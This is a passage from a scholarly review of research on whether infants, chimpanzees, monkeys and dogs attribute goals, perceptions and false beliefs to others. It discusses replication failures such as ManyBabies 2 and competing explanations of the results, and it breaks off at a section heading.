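Moll, Carpenter and Tomasello (2007) wrote that nobody had shown that children under two know what another person can and can't see at a given moment. Infants understand that looking is directed at an object several months after they understand this about grasping, so Moll and colleagues thought it unlikely that a one-year-old could learn what people know just by watching them look at things. Meltzoff and Brooks (2008) suggest that infants may learn about others' vision partly from their own, by turning to see things, closing their eyes and peering around obstacles. It isn't clear how much of this a five-month-old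 could have done.

*Can 5-month-old infants consider the perspective of a novel eyeless agent?* (Choi, Luo and Baillargeon, 2021) reports evidence that they can. Sixty-four infants watched an unfamiliar agent with no eyes repeatedly approach object A while a screen stood between the agent and object B. The infants treated this as a preference for A if B stuck out above the screen, but not if the screen hid B completely. Choi and colleagues conclude that the infants interpreted the agent's actions using its incomplete picture of the scene.

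The missing eyes make the result more impressive, because infants can't have followed a rule about where eyes point. The result is also harder to interpret, because infants may be treating an object as available to the agent only if there is a clear line between the two. This rule would explain the effect of the protruding object without assuming that infants attribute sight to the agent. It would need an addition to explain the 2007 result, since the woman had no clear line to B after she had put it in place. For example, infants might also treat any object that an agent has handled as available to it.

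Baillargeon and colleagues object that as results accumulate, explaining them by behaviour rules will require a new rule for each. This resembles Bennett's standard for crediting Sarah with beliefs about beliefs. The infant evidence seems to meet that standard better than Sarah's choices did, because the findings about screens, covers and handled objects all follow from the idea that people act on what they have seen. But two rules are still not many, and Baillargeon and her collaborators ran several of the key experiments.

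Defenders of the teleological stance can also revise it. *The practical other* (2018) argues that we mostly understand people by the objective reasons for what they do, and proposes "teleology-in-perspective" for cases where people's perspectives differ. An infant could apply a modest version of this to the screens by taking the world as she knows it, leaving out whatever the agent hasn't encountered, and working out what action would be efficient in what remains.

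That revision drops the claim that infants consult only their own picture of the world, which I think the screen experiments count against. On the revised account, infants do something close to attributing seeing and knowing, the factive states. They don't need to attribute beliefs, because everything in the agent's reduced world is true. The woman who can't see B may have no opinion about what is in front of the opaque screen, and the infant can explain her reaching without supposing that she has one.

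Liu (2021) lists goals, costs and perception among the things infants can represent, but considers it an open question whether infants combine these into a coherent theory of other people. The screen results suggest that infants combine goals with perception to some extent, and so do tests of ignorance. According to Baillargeon and colleagues, if a person saw someone hide her favourite toy in a box, infants aged six to eighteen months expect her to search that box. If she was away at the time, they have no expectation about which box she will choose. Part of this evidence was still unpublished in 2016. To test whether infants attribute beliefs, experimenters have to give the person a reason to choose the wrong box.

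## Do infants track false beliefs?

In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon tested fifteen-month-olds with a wordless task similar to Maxi's story. A woman put a toy slice of watermelon in a green box that stood beside a yellow one, and on the next trials she reached into the green box as though to get the toy. Then, while she was out of sight, the toy slid into the yellow box. She came back and reached into one of the boxes. According to the summary in *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks*, infants looked for less time when she reached into the green box, where she had left the toy, than when she reached into the yellow box, where it now was.

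These infants might just have got used to seeing her reach into the green box. Onishi and Baillargeon therefore had another group see the woman watch the toy move to the yellow box. After she left, it moved back to the green one. This second group looked longer when she reached into the green box, even though the toy was in there and she had always reached there before. They seemed to expect her to act on what she had last seen. Children usually don't pass a verbal false-belief test until they are almost three years older than these infants.

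Psychologists already had a hint that where children look might reveal their understanding better than what they say. In 1994, Wendy Clements and Josef Perner told children about a mouse called Sam, whose home had two exits with a box in front of each. Sam thinks his cheese is in one box, but the children know that it is now in the other. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) reports that when the children heard Sam was coming to look for his cheese, most of the young three-year-olds looked at the exit by the box where he thought it was. When asked, they said he would come out of the other exit. Clements and Perner found no sign that children under three took Sam's belief into account in where they looked.

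Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported in 2007 that 25-month-olds could track a false belief if there was no story to follow. They used the display with a woman behind two windows and a puppet that hides a ball. In the test, a phone rings and the woman turns away. The puppet removes the ball from the scene before she turns back, so the children aren't drawn to look where it really is.

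| What the woman sees | What she misses | Where she should reach |
|---|---|---|
| The puppet puts the ball in the left box, then moves it to the right box | The puppet takes the ball away | Right |
| The puppet puts the ball in the left box | The puppet moves the ball to the right box, then takes it away | Left |

A child who always looked where the ball had last been would look to the right in both versions, and one who always looked where it had first been would look to the left in both, so either child would be correct in only one version. Seventeen of the twenty children in the analysis looked first at the window the woman should use.

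In 2009, David Buttelmann, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello tested eighteen-month-olds by letting them help a man. He put a toy in one of two boxes and left. While he was away, an experimenter moved the toy to the other box and locked both. The man came back and struggled to open the box where he had left the toy. The infants tended to go to the other box and get the toy for him. If he had watched the experimenter move it, they tended to help him open the empty box instead, as though they thought he wanted something other than the toy.

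This seems the weakest of the three as evidence about false beliefs. An infant would have just as good a reason to fetch the toy if it thought only that the man didn't know where the toy was. Priewasser, Perner and colleagues asked in the title of a 2018 paper whether such helping reflects "mentalism or teleology", and other researchers count their study among the failures to replicate early findings on mindreading.

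### Repeating the experiments

Southgate and Csibra later joined Kampis and colleagues to repeat the 2007 experiment. The team tested 160 two-year-olds, half in Copenhagen and half in Budapest. They used the original videos but replaced the phone's ring with a bell, in case toddlers in 2019 didn't recognise the original sound. They registered their methods and analyses before collecting data. They excluded 70 children for reasons such as inattention and procedural errors.

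Schuwerk and colleagues had already filmed their own version in Salzburg and shown it to 48 two- and three-year-olds. *Eighteen-month-olds' memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task* reports a similar test. The table shows how many children looked first at the correct side before the test, when the woman knew where the ball was, and during it, when she didn't.

| Study | Correct before the test | Correct during the test |
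|---|---|---|
| Southgate, Senju and Csibra, 2007 | 20 of 31 | 17 of 20 |
| Schuwerk and colleagues, first experiment | 21 of 48 | 7 of 20 |
| Kampis and colleagues | 49 of 90 | 22 of 49 |
| *Eighteen-month-olds' memory interference and distraction* | not used to select infants | 7 of 22 |

None of the later test results differs reliably from chance. But in the two later studies with figures for both stages, only about half of the children looked at the correct window even when the woman had seen everything, so their failures during the test are weak evidence of whether they can track beliefs.

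The same problem may have affected the original study, even though it left out children who had looked at the wrong window before the test. If 31 children look at random, there is about a 7% chance that at least 20 of them will look at the correct window. Kampis and colleagues concede that children in the original study may have been exploring the display or reacting to the lights. They conclude that the 2007 finding should no longer count as evidence that two-year-olds attribute false beliefs, but they don't take their own result as evidence that two-year-olds can't.

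Kampis and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and Leslie that tested whether adults and young children would look where a mistaken person would search for an object. Both groups did if the object had left the scene, but neither did if it was still in the other box. The adults surely knew where the person would search, so their eye movements must have failed to show it.

Adults have done better than toddlers on the original test. In their second experiment, Schuwerk and colleagues again found no effect in 78 toddlers but found one in 115 adults. However, many adults also failed to anticipate the reach when no false belief was involved. A 2018 review by Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy covered 65 published and unpublished studies of children and adults, most of which used anticipatory looking. Partial and complete failures outnumbered complete successes.

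Anticipatory looking could be a poor measure even if infants do understand false beliefs, so results from other methods matter. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) fully replicated evidence that two-year-olds are sensitive to what other people don't know. But in their looking-time tests of false belief, eighteen-month-olds didn't seem to have a clear expectation about what the mistaken person would do. I find this more worrying than the failures with the two windows, because looking-time tests don't require infants to predict anything before it happens.

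### The bear and the mouse

ManyBabies is a network of laboratories that jointly run the same infant experiments. Its second project, ManyBabies 2, brought together researchers who had reported early mindreading and researchers who had failed to find it. They first tested whether people expect different behavior from an agent who knows where something is and one who doesn't, which is simpler than testing whether people track false beliefs.

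Schuwerk and colleagues report the results, and Zimmer's *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (2025) includes the full manuscript. The participants watched a cartoon bear chase a mouse. The mouse ran into a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, came out of one of its two lower exits and hid in the box beside that exit. The bear followed through the tunnel and found the mouse. After four rounds, the mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other. In the knowledge condition, the bear watched the mouse change boxes. In the ignorance condition, the bear saw the mouse enter the tunnel but was away until the mouse was in the second box. The bear then went into the tunnel and the film froze for four seconds.

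If the participants were keeping track of what the bear knew, they should have looked more at the exit near the mouse when the bear knew where it was. These are the estimated shares of looking at the two exits that went to the one near the mouse:

| Participants | Bear knows | Bear doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 703 adults | 58% | 38% |
| 521 toddlers, 18 to 27 months | 56% | 66% |

The adults did what the researchers predicted. They even tended to expect the ignorant bear to come out on the wrong side, although it had no reason to choose that side. This resembles the perceptual access reasoning that Fabricius attributes to four- and five-year-olds.

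The toddlers distinguished the two conditions, but in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Their looking times were about 21 times more probable if the conditions differed than if they didn't, though their first looks were inconclusive. Neither age nor how well they had anticipated in the earlier rounds explained the pattern.

The researchers suggest that toddlers may have been too busy watching the mouse to notice what the bear saw. While the mouse changed boxes, adults looked back and forth between the two animals nearly twice as often as toddlers did. However, toddlers who looked back and forth more didn't do any better on the test. The researchers also suggest that toddlers understood the bear's ignorance so well that they expected the mouse to signal to it, and so watched the mouse's side. The researchers admit that nothing in the data directly supports this explanation.

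Boredom seems more plausible. Over the first four rounds, the share of toddlers' looking directed at the correct exit fell by about five percentage points each time, to about 62%. If it had kept falling at that rate, it would have been about 57% in the next round, almost exactly the share observed when the bear knew where the mouse was. In the ignorance condition, toddlers may have regained interest because the bear behaved differently, but they could have noticed its longer absence without considering what it had missed.

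Other evidence suggests that two-year-olds have some sense of what people know. In another of Zimmer's studies, 27-month-olds heard that one character "knows" an object is in one box and another "thinks" it is in a different box. At first they looked more at the box chosen by the character who "knows", but this preference reversed after a narrator asked where the object was. If children this age can tell these words apart, the film may have caused the problem with the bear.

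The ManyBabies 2 paper was under review at *Child Development* in 2025, and Lancaster University's repository listed it as a preprint in February 2026. The team had planned to test false beliefs next, but now wants to understand the toddlers' results first. ManyBabies is running a follow-up at more than thirty laboratories that measures toddlers' and adults' pupils, which may reveal a reaction to an event they didn't predict. Just testing more toddlers probably wouldn't help. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) look back on ten years of these projects and conclude that infant research methods have limitations that testing more babies can't fix.

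### Four explanations of the early results

Baillargeon and colleagues think that infants already have a concept of false belief, but that verbal tests hide it because they place too many other demands on the child. If so, younger children should pass a verbal test that reduces those demands. Peipei Setoh, Rose Scott and Baillargeon reported in 2016 that two-and-a-half-year-olds passed such a test when they had practised answering "where" questions and did not know where the missing object was.

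Perner and Ted Ruffman suggested in 2005 that Onishi and Baillargeon's infants had learned a rule about behaviour, for example that people look for things where they last saw them. Infants have plenty of chances to notice this at home. They might also have linked the woman, the toy and the box in memory, and looked longer when she reached into a box that didn't match that memory.

Perner and the philosopher Johannes Roessler later explained how such infants could become three-year-olds who fail Maxi's test. In their account, young children take the teleological stance, which means they expect people to do what the facts give them good reason to do. The chocolate is in the green cupboard, so three-year-olds confidently point there. At about four, children start to consider what would be reasonable from Maxi's point of view. A younger child may look at the right place because a regularity guides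 her eyes, but she can't yet use it as a reason for her answer. This would explain why some children looked at one of Sam's exits but named the other.

*Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, a study of infants about sixteen months old, might also help to separate beliefs from regularities by switching the person. One woman sees a toy cup go into a yellow box and disappears from view, and the cup moves back to a green box. A second woman then takes the first woman's place and reaches into one of the boxes. The paper reports that infants extended the first woman's belief to the second. That is odd if they understand beliefs, because one person's mistake needn't be anyone else's, and infants of about this age don't extend one person's preference for a toy to another person.

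Cecilia Heyes proposes that general processes such as attention and memory produce results that resemble mindreading, which she calls submentalising. Her explanation doesn't require infants to know anything about how people search. For example, the phone in the 2007 experiment might have distracted the children as well as the woman. If they then failed to take in what the puppet did next, they would look where they last remembered the ball, which is also where the woman last saw it. Heyes's explanation predicts that children would look at the same place if a noise distracted them and no woman were present.

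Submentalising also suggests that easily distracted infants should do better. *Eighteen-month-olds' memory interference and distraction* tested this with a version of a hiding game in which infants who have repeatedly found a toy in one place often keep searching there after it has moved. Infants' memory interference and distraction in this game were not associated with where they looked in the false-belief test. But only seven of the 22 infants looked where the woman should have thought the ball was, so there was little success for submentalising to explain.

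In 2011, Senju, Southgate and colleagues tried to rule out both behaviour rules and submentalising. Some eighteen-month-olds played with an ordinary blindfold, and others with a trick one that looked the same but was see-through. All of them then watched a woman wearing a blindfold while a puppet took an object away. Only the infants who had played with the ordinary blindfold looked where she should have believed the object was. The display was equally distracting for both groups, and any rule about what a blindfolded person visibly does would apply equally to both. An infant could still combine her experience of the blindfold with the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. The result also depends on anticipatory looking.

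Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly propose that people have a simple, efficient system for tracking something like beliefs, and a slower, more flexible ability to reason about beliefs themselves. The simple system tracks which objects an agent has encountered, meaning roughly that they were nearby and in view. The agent "registers" an object at the place where she last encountered it, and the observer expects her to act as though it is still there. If someone moves a toy behind her back, her registration is wrong, much as a belief would be.

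But registration links an agent to an object and a place, without including how the agent thinks of the object. Someone who relies on registration should therefore have trouble tracking another person's mistake about an object's identity. In 2013, Jason Low and Joseph Watts tested this with a toy that was blue on one side and red on the other. A man who liked blue things saw the blue side as the toy went into a box. The toy turned around out of his sight, then crossed to another box with its red side facing him. He should think there are two toys and that the blue one is still in the first box. Adults could say this when asked, but their first looks didn't reflect it. Their first looks were correct when a toy had simply moved.

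Scott and Baillargeon had reported in 2009 that eighteen-month-olds can take account of someone's mistake about an object's identity. A woman always hid a key in a toy penguin that came apart, never in a similar one that didn't. While she was away, someone put the first penguin together and placed it under a transparent cover, then hid the other under an opaque one. When she came back, she should have taken the visible penguin for the solid one and looked for the other under the opaque cover. Infants looked longer when she didn't. If infants are tracking her mistake about which penguin is which, registration isn't enough to explain their response. Butterfill and Apperly could reply that infants only had to track what kind of penguin she expected in each place, but that reply would make their predicted limit harder to test.

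| Explanation | Someone moves an object behind an agent's back | The agent mistakes one object for another | A noise distracts the infant, with no agent present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early concept of belief | Infants expect her to search the old place | They expect her to act on the mistake | No similar effect |
| Learned regularities | The same | It depends on what rules they have learned | No similar effect |
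| Submentalising | They look at the old place if the display makes them forget the move | It depends on the display | They look at the same place as when there is an agent |
| Minimal system | The same as for an early concept of belief | They fail to take the mistake into account | No similar effect |

### Which explanations do the replications weaken?

The failed replications are a problem for Baillargeon's critics as well as for Baillargeon, though people often treat them as a victory for the critics. All four explanations were attempts to account for infants' success when an object moves behind someone's back, so if infants don't reliably succeed, each explanation has less to explain. A toddler who had learned that people look for things where they last saw them should have looked at the correct window in Copenhagen and Budapest, and so should one who tracked what the woman registered.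 If the phone had distracted the children in 2007, one would expect the bell to distract children too, since the rest of the video was the same.

The results still count more against the claim that infants have a concept of belief, because that claim depends so heavily on the early successes. Its defenders can say that the failed tests were too demanding, and this may be true of the bear and the mouse. But tests that measure looking were supposed to be the easy ones. If infants can fail even these while understanding belief, defenders need to say in advance which tests are easy enough, because otherwise no failure could count against their claim.

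Powell and colleagues' results would make sense if young children keep track of what people have and haven't seen, but form no particular expectation about someone who has missed something. This would fit the view that children understand knowledge before belief. However, if young children do keep track of what people have and haven't seen, ManyBabies 2 should have provided clear evidence of it, and it didn't.

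Toddlers' failures leave Perner and Roessler's explanation of what changes at age four mostly unaffected, because it relies on what children say about Maxi rather than where infants look. It may even become simpler if there is no early success to explain. The failures also largely don't affect Butterfill and Apperly's claim that adults have a separate, limited system, though the evidence for it comes from the same kind of anticipatory looking. Kampis and colleagues caution against using their result to dismiss findings from other species, since researchers have adapted these displays for apes.

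## Do other animals see movers as pursuing goals?

Apes and monkeys can't answer questions about Maxi either, so psychologists have tested them with displays designed for infants. In 2004, Claudia Uller published a study that used a version of the jumping-circle test with four infant chimpanzees, aged five to eleven months. Sitting in a high chair or on a caretaker's lap, they watched a blue block jump over a wall to reach a red ball. Uller then removed the wall and showed them the block making the same jump and the block moving straight to the ball.

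The chimpanzees looked at the jump for an average of 6.0 seconds and at the straight approach for 2.4. A few weeks before or after, the same four chimpanzees saw a control version in which the wall stood behind the block and the block jumped anyway. In the control, they looked at the jump for 2.7 seconds and at the straight approach for 5.7, although the difference was not quite statistically significant.

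As with the human infants, the control rules out a simple preference for jumps or familiar movements, but the chimpanzees could still have learned that the block jumps when a wall is in front of it. The study also tested only four animals. Uller had already retracted an earlier study of adult chimpanzees because the trials varied in length. She thought the new result suggested a disposition to recognise goals, but that it was too early to say anything about intentions.

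Rochat, Serra and colleagues (2008) showed macaques a human hand instead of shapes. In three looking-time experiments, the monkeys looked longer at less efficient actions, as infants do, but only when the action had a goal they could perceive and already knew. They didn't look longer when the movement had no goal or an unusual one.

This counts against the idea that macaques simply like watching roundabout movements. It is less clear why the goal had to be familiar. The monkeys may have seen hands take food so often that they knew what a normal reach looks like, and responded to that more than to efficiency. Or they may understand efficiency but need experience to recognise a hand's goal, much as Skerry and her colleagues thought that sticky mittens helped three-month-olds identify a person's goal. Either way, the macaques seem to depend more on experience than one-year-old humans, who had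 no prior experience with the circles and rectangles they were shown.

### The hand and the claw

Kano and Call's *Great Apes Generate Goal-Based Action Predictions* (2014) adapted Woodward's bear-and-ball test. Twenty-two bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans watched films of a human hand reaching for one of two objects, always the same one. The objects then swapped places, and the hand moved forward and stopped halfway between them. An eye tracker showed that the apes looked ahead to the object the hand had taken before, in its new place. When a mechanical claw made the same movements, the apes made no prediction.

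If the apes had only linked one object with whatever kept touching it, they should have made the same prediction for the claw. But they had seen hands pick things up all their lives and claws rarely or never, so they may have learned that hands tend to go back for the same thing. The claw's arm also ran out of the picture, so something off-screen could have been moving it. *Unwilling or unable?* (Völter, Lonardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a looking-time study in which dogs similarly seemed to expect a person, but not a black box, to keep approaching the same object.

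Other experiments have let the animals choose a container. Medical Xpress (2007) reported a study in which tamarins, rhesus macaques and chimpanzees watched a person either grasp one of two containers or flop a hand onto it as if by accident. All three species chose that container more often when the person had grasped it. The animals could have understood that the person meant to take hold of the container, or they could have learned that people grasp things worth having. A later study of Tonkean macaques and capuchins, in which the experimenter marked containers on purpose or by accident, found no evidence that the monkeys recognised the experimenter's goal.

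### Unwilling or unable?

When an action succeeds, its goal and its outcome are the same, so an observer's reaction doesn't show which of the two it is responding to. When an action fails, the outcome differs from the goal. Suppose a keeper has been passing grapes to a chimpanzee through a hole and then stops. She may be teasing it, or she may keep dropping the grape. The chimpanzee gets no grape in either case, but the keeper is trying to give it one only in the second.

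Behne, Carpenter and colleagues tested infants this way with toys in *Unwilling versus unable* (2005). Infants of nine, twelve and eighteen months were more impatient when the adult wouldn't hand over the toy than when she couldn't. Six-month-olds showed no difference.

A year earlier, Call, Hare and colleagues had reported in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'* that chimpanzees also distinguish an experimenter who won't give them food from one who can't. But according to Völter and colleagues, the twelve chimpanzees begged and protested more when the experimenter teased them than when something blocked him from passing the food, but not more than when he was clumsy. They left sooner when he teased them than when he was clumsy, but not sooner than when he was blocked. So neither measure separated teasing from both kinds of inability.

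To test whether the chimpanzees were just reacting to the sight of food they couldn't have, Call and colleagues included a condition in which the experimenter put the food down and walked out. The chimpanzees begged and protested less, and left earlier, than when he stayed. This suggests that their behaviour was partly aimed at him, but not that they understood why he was keeping the food.

Canteloup and Meunier (2017), in *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*, tested fifteen Tonkean macaques with a raisin. In all three conditions, the experimenter moved her hand to and from a feeding hole in the same way. In the first, she held the raisin and the hole was open. In the second, a shutter covered the hole. In the third, she left the raisin on the table and moved a pebble instead, as though distracted.

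| Average per trial | Unwilling | Unable | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent trying to grab what she held | 35% | 14% | 6% |
| Time spent looking elsewhere | 32% | 47% | 46% |
| Begging gestures | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Time spent threatening her | 0.48% | 0.09% | 0.02% |

Because her movements were the same, the monkeys can't have been responding to how she moved. But the obvious difference between the first two conditions was the shutter, and a monkey has much more reason to grab at a raisin through an open hole than at one behind plastic. Canteloup and Meunier acknowledge that a behaviour rule about barriers and food could explain their results. Comparing a teasing person with a clumsy one avoids this problem, since the hole is open both times, but then the movements differ, so the monkeys still have a visible cue to respond to.

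The effect also varies in direction, since infants looked away more when the adult was unwilling, while the macaques looked away less. Canteloup and Meunier had predicted this, but if researchers can take either more or less looking away as a sign of understanding, the test is easier to pass than it appears. Six capuchins provide somewhat better evidence, because they responded differently to unwilling and unable actions when a person performed them but not when rods did.

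### Dogs and dropped sausage

In *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*, Schünemann, Keller and colleagues (2021) tested 51 dogs. An experimenter fed each dog through a gap in a transparent partition that the dog could walk around. Then she pulled the food back, dropped it, or found the gap blocked. In each case, she left the food on the floor on her side. The researchers reasoned that a dog should hesitate to take food that she meant to keep. On average, 43% of a dog's total waiting time came when she had pulled the food back, 32% when she had dropped it and 25% when the gap was blocked.

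Völter and colleagues point out that the experimenter said "ha-ha!" when she teased the dogs, "oops!" when she dropped the food and "oh!" when she couldn't get it through. Pet dogs may have learned at home that "oops!" means dropped food. In their own study, Völter and colleagues therefore had the experimenter wear a mask and keep silent. The dogs couldn't get around the barrier to the sausage, and software tracked their movements from eight cameras so that the results didn't depend only on human judgement. The researchers also registered their predictions in advance. Across two experiments with 96 dogs, the dogs were again more impatient when the experimenter teased them than when the experimenter was unable to give them the food.

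After the second experiment, however, the dogs showed no preference between the two experimenters. We might expect a dog to favour one experimenter later if it had concluded that the other didn't want it to have the sausage, but not if it had only been following what a hand was doing with the sausage at that moment. This is close to the distinction between a desire and a goal, and the dogs' behaviour gives us no reason to think they understood desires as well as goals.

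The evidence that dogs see others as pursuing goals is mixed. In a study modelled on the head-touch experiment, dogs watched another dog pull a rod with its paw, either with a ball in its mouth or with its mouth free. They tended to use their own paws only if the other dog's mouth had been free. Later work suggested that the ball had distracted them, as the blanket may have distracted the infants.

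### How strong is the case for goals?

In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (2008), Call and Tomasello concluded that chimpanzees understand others' goals and intentions, citing "solid evidence". In *Theory of mind in animals*, Krupenye and Call explain why many researchers agree, even though each experiment has a simpler explanation. Apes wait for a person who is trying to feed them, tell deliberate actions from accidents, help others and complete actions they have seen fail. An understanding of goals would explain all of these behaviours, whereas sceptics have to propose a separate behaviour rule for each.

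I find this fairly persuasive about goals, for much the same reason that the variety of infant results is persuasive. It is less persuasive about desires. A chimpanzee can treat a clumsy keeper's movements as attempts to pass a grape without thinking the keeper wants to pass it, and Csibra argued that the same holds for infants. To show that animals understand desires, experimenters need cases where an animal learns what an individual prefers and uses that knowledge in a new situation.

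### The gorilla and the elephant

*Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?* (Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a video game. Chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo touched a screen to steer an invisible player through a virtual landscape, and got fruit when the player caught an animal. They then met two competitors, a gorilla that chased only dogs and an elephant that chased only rabbits. Both were faster than the player. In the test, a dog and a rabbit appeared with one of the competitors, and the chimpanzee had to go after the animal that competitor didn't chase.

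For the first six chimpanzees, the researchers balanced the training so that each pairing of competitor and prey brought the same number of rewards. This meant a chimpanzee couldn't pass just by associating dogs with fewer rewards when the gorilla was present. All six performed at chance, no better than they did with two other prey animals for which they had never seen the competitors' preferences. Each also favoured one side of the screen.

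The researchers tested another nine chimpanzees without the balancing and with a boar instead of the dog. A simple association would now have been enough to succeed, but eight still performed at chance and the ninth did worse.

This second failure makes the first harder to interpret. If chimpanzees didn't use even a plain association between a competitor and a lost reward, something about the game probably got in the way, so we can learn little from their failure about whether they understand preferences. They may not have cared enough to work out what the competitor would do, since going to the same side every time won them fruit about half the time. The training also gave them little evidence of a preference, because they never saw a competitor choose between two kinds of prey. Infants in Woodward's test don't infer a preference either if only one toy is available at first.

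Tests with real people and food have produced conflicting results. In a 2018 experiment, chimpanzees learned which foods two people tended to pick and used this to choose whom to take food from. In a 2024 study, all four kinds of great ape failed to work out which food a competitor with the same tastes would have left for them. The apes may have been unable to resist reaching for their own favourite.

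### Banging on the monkey

When the gorilla or the elephant took their prey, some chimpanzees grunted, spat at the screen or banged on the animal's image. Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes*, brought back six of these chimpanzees to find out what had provoked them.

The new competitors were a capuchin, a rhesus macaque, a blue cube and a red pyramid. For each chimpanzee, one monkey and one shape moved while the other two stayed stationary. A moving competitor started nearer the prey and always reached it first. A stationary competitor stood beside the prey, which fell over after five seconds, before the chimpanzee could get there. In half of all trials the competitor left the prey alone, so that the chimpanzees kept winning some fruit.

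Each chimpanzee had 240 trials that it couldn't win. The researchers recorded whether it made any emotional response clearly directed at the competitor, such as hitting the screen within three centimetres of it. Banging was the most common response, occurring in 84% of the trials with a response.

The chimpanzees responded significantly more often to the monkeys than to the shapes (*p* = 0.004), and the difference was significant for five of the six chimpanzees individually. They didn't respond significantly more to moving competitors than to still ones (*p* = 0.06), but this result is too close to the usual threshold of 0.05 to show that movement makes no difference. However, the chimpanzees had more time to respond to moving competitors, because those trials ran for about 25 seconds after the prey fell, compared with 15 for still ones.

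The chimpanzees lost just as often to the cube as to the monkeys, so frustration alone can't explain why they banged more on the monkeys. They could have come to associate monkeys with losing, but Rapport Munro and colleagues think this unlikely because five of the six responded within the first two sessions. I don't think that rules it out, because these chimpanzees had already lost fruit to a gorilla and an elephant in an earlier experiment, and may have associated animals with losing before this one began.

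The trials in which the competitor left the prey alone, so that the chimpanzees had nothing to lose, are more revealing. In these, the chimpanzees responded to a monkey 24 times and to a shape only twice. Sometimes a chimpanzee went over to bang on a monkey before collecting the prey. This looks deliberate, as Rapport Munro and colleagues argue. But chimpanzees might bang on a monkey because it is a monkey, whatever they think it is trying to do.

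The monkeys and shapes also differed in how they moved. The moving monkey walked, while the moving shape glided. Even the still monkey bobbed its head slightly. The researchers didn't count the bobbing as self-propulsion, but it might have made the still monkey seem alive.

### Are infants readier than chimpanzees to see goals in shapes?

Rapport Munro and colleagues think the chimpanzees resemble humans, who also use animal features to identify agents and don't assume that everything that moves by itself is an agent. That fits the finding that infants expect a shape to take an efficient route even when nothing suggests it is moving by itself. But infants see goals in plain circles, whereas the chimpanzees mostly left the cube and the pyramid alone.

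The results may differ partly because the infants and chimpanzees saw different movements. The circle in the infant experiment jumped when something blocked its way, whereas the cube and the pyramid only travelled in straight lines across open ground. A moving shape approached one kind of prey and moved away from the other, which is some evidence of a goal, but the chimpanzees had to notice this across many trials.

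The measures may also pick up different things. An infant who looks longer at a pointless jump had some expectation about the circle's path. A chimpanzee that bangs on a monkey is threatening it, and threats are worth making only to something that might respond. The chimpanzee could fully expect the cube to go for the boar and still see no point in threatening the cube. Similarly, people can predict that a robot vacuum cleaner will go around a chair without seeing any reason to talk to it.

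Rapport Munro and colleagues define agents as things with mental states, which is more than the teleological stance requires. Their results therefore don't conflict with Uller's finding that chimpanzees seemed to expect a plain block to take the direct route. In another study, bonobos watched shapes with some animal features help or hinder one another, and preferred the hinderers.

Rapport Munro and colleagues suggest giving chimpanzees a featureless box that goes straight to its target when the way is clear and takes a detour when it is blocked. Researchers would need to record where the chimpanzees look as well as what they hit, because a chimpanzee might anticipate the box's route without ever touching the box.

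## Do chimpanzees understand what others see?

A chimpanzee that understands seeing should behave differently toward someone who can see it than toward someone who can't. In the 1990s, Daniel Povinelli's laboratory in Louisiana found little sign that chimpanzees make this distinction. A few years later, Brian Hare and his colleagues found that chimpanzees competing for food seem to make it quite well.

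### The bucket test

Povinelli and Eddy (1996), in *What Young Chimpanzees Know about Seeing*, let chimpanzees beg for food from one of two people, only one of whom could see them. The chimpanzees chose a person facing them over one with her back turned. But they begged as readily from a person with a bucket over her head as from one holding a bucket on her shoulder. They also failed to distinguish a person with a blindfold over her eyes from one with a blindfold over her mouth. Over fifteen experiments, they seemed to go by the direction a person's body faced and to ignore her face and eyes. Children aged two to five passed the same tests.

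According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Povinelli began his career as an enthusiast for chimpanzee mindreading. He and Eddy later concluded that non-human animals probably don't understand even seeing.

Critics objected that chimpanzees may not know that people can't see through buckets. However, Povinelli and Vonk (2003) note in *Chimpanzee minds* that the experimenters had given the chimpanzees experience with buckets, blindfolds and cardboard screens before the test. A chimpanzee could learn from this that a bucket makes everything dark for itself and still not apply the lesson to a person, but we would expect that failure if it didn't understand what the person could see.

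### Competing for food

According to Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), Hare and his colleagues tried a different approach because almost all the failures had come from tests in which chimpanzees had to communicate cooperatively with humans, while many of the promising observations from the wild involved competition with other chimpanzees.

Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (conspecifics are members of the same species), therefore made chimpanzees compete with one another. They first identified the dominant member of each pair, the one that usually got the food when both wanted it. The dominant and the subordinate then waited behind doors on opposite sides of a room about three metres square, with two pieces of food on the floor between them. A short plastic pipe hid one piece from the dominant, but the subordinate could see both.

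The subordinates tended to go for the hidden piece first, and they got more hidden food than visible food. A subordinate might do this by watching which piece the dominant was heading for and taking the other. To rule this out, Hare and colleagues gave subordinates a small head start, so they had to choose before the dominant came in.

Several things had changed since the begging experiments:

| | Povinelli and Eddy | Hare and colleagues |
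|---|---|---|
| The others | Two people who might hand over food | One chimpanzee that would take the food |
| What the subject chooses between | Two people | Two pieces of food |
| What blocks the view | Often something on the person's head or face | A barrier next to the food |
| How the subject responds | A begging gesture | Going to get the food |

Because these changed together, we can't tell from the two experiments alone whether competition made the difference. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2006) emphasise that their experiment was a natural contest without arbitrary cues such as masks. On this view, the begging chimpanzees understood seeing but didn't use that understanding in such a strange situation.

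Povinelli and Vonk argue that chimpanzees are more likely to pass a natural test, such as competing for food, but that passing it is weaker evidence that they understand what others see. If chimpanzees often compete for food, evolution or long experience may have given them special rules for doing so.

### Which food did they want first?

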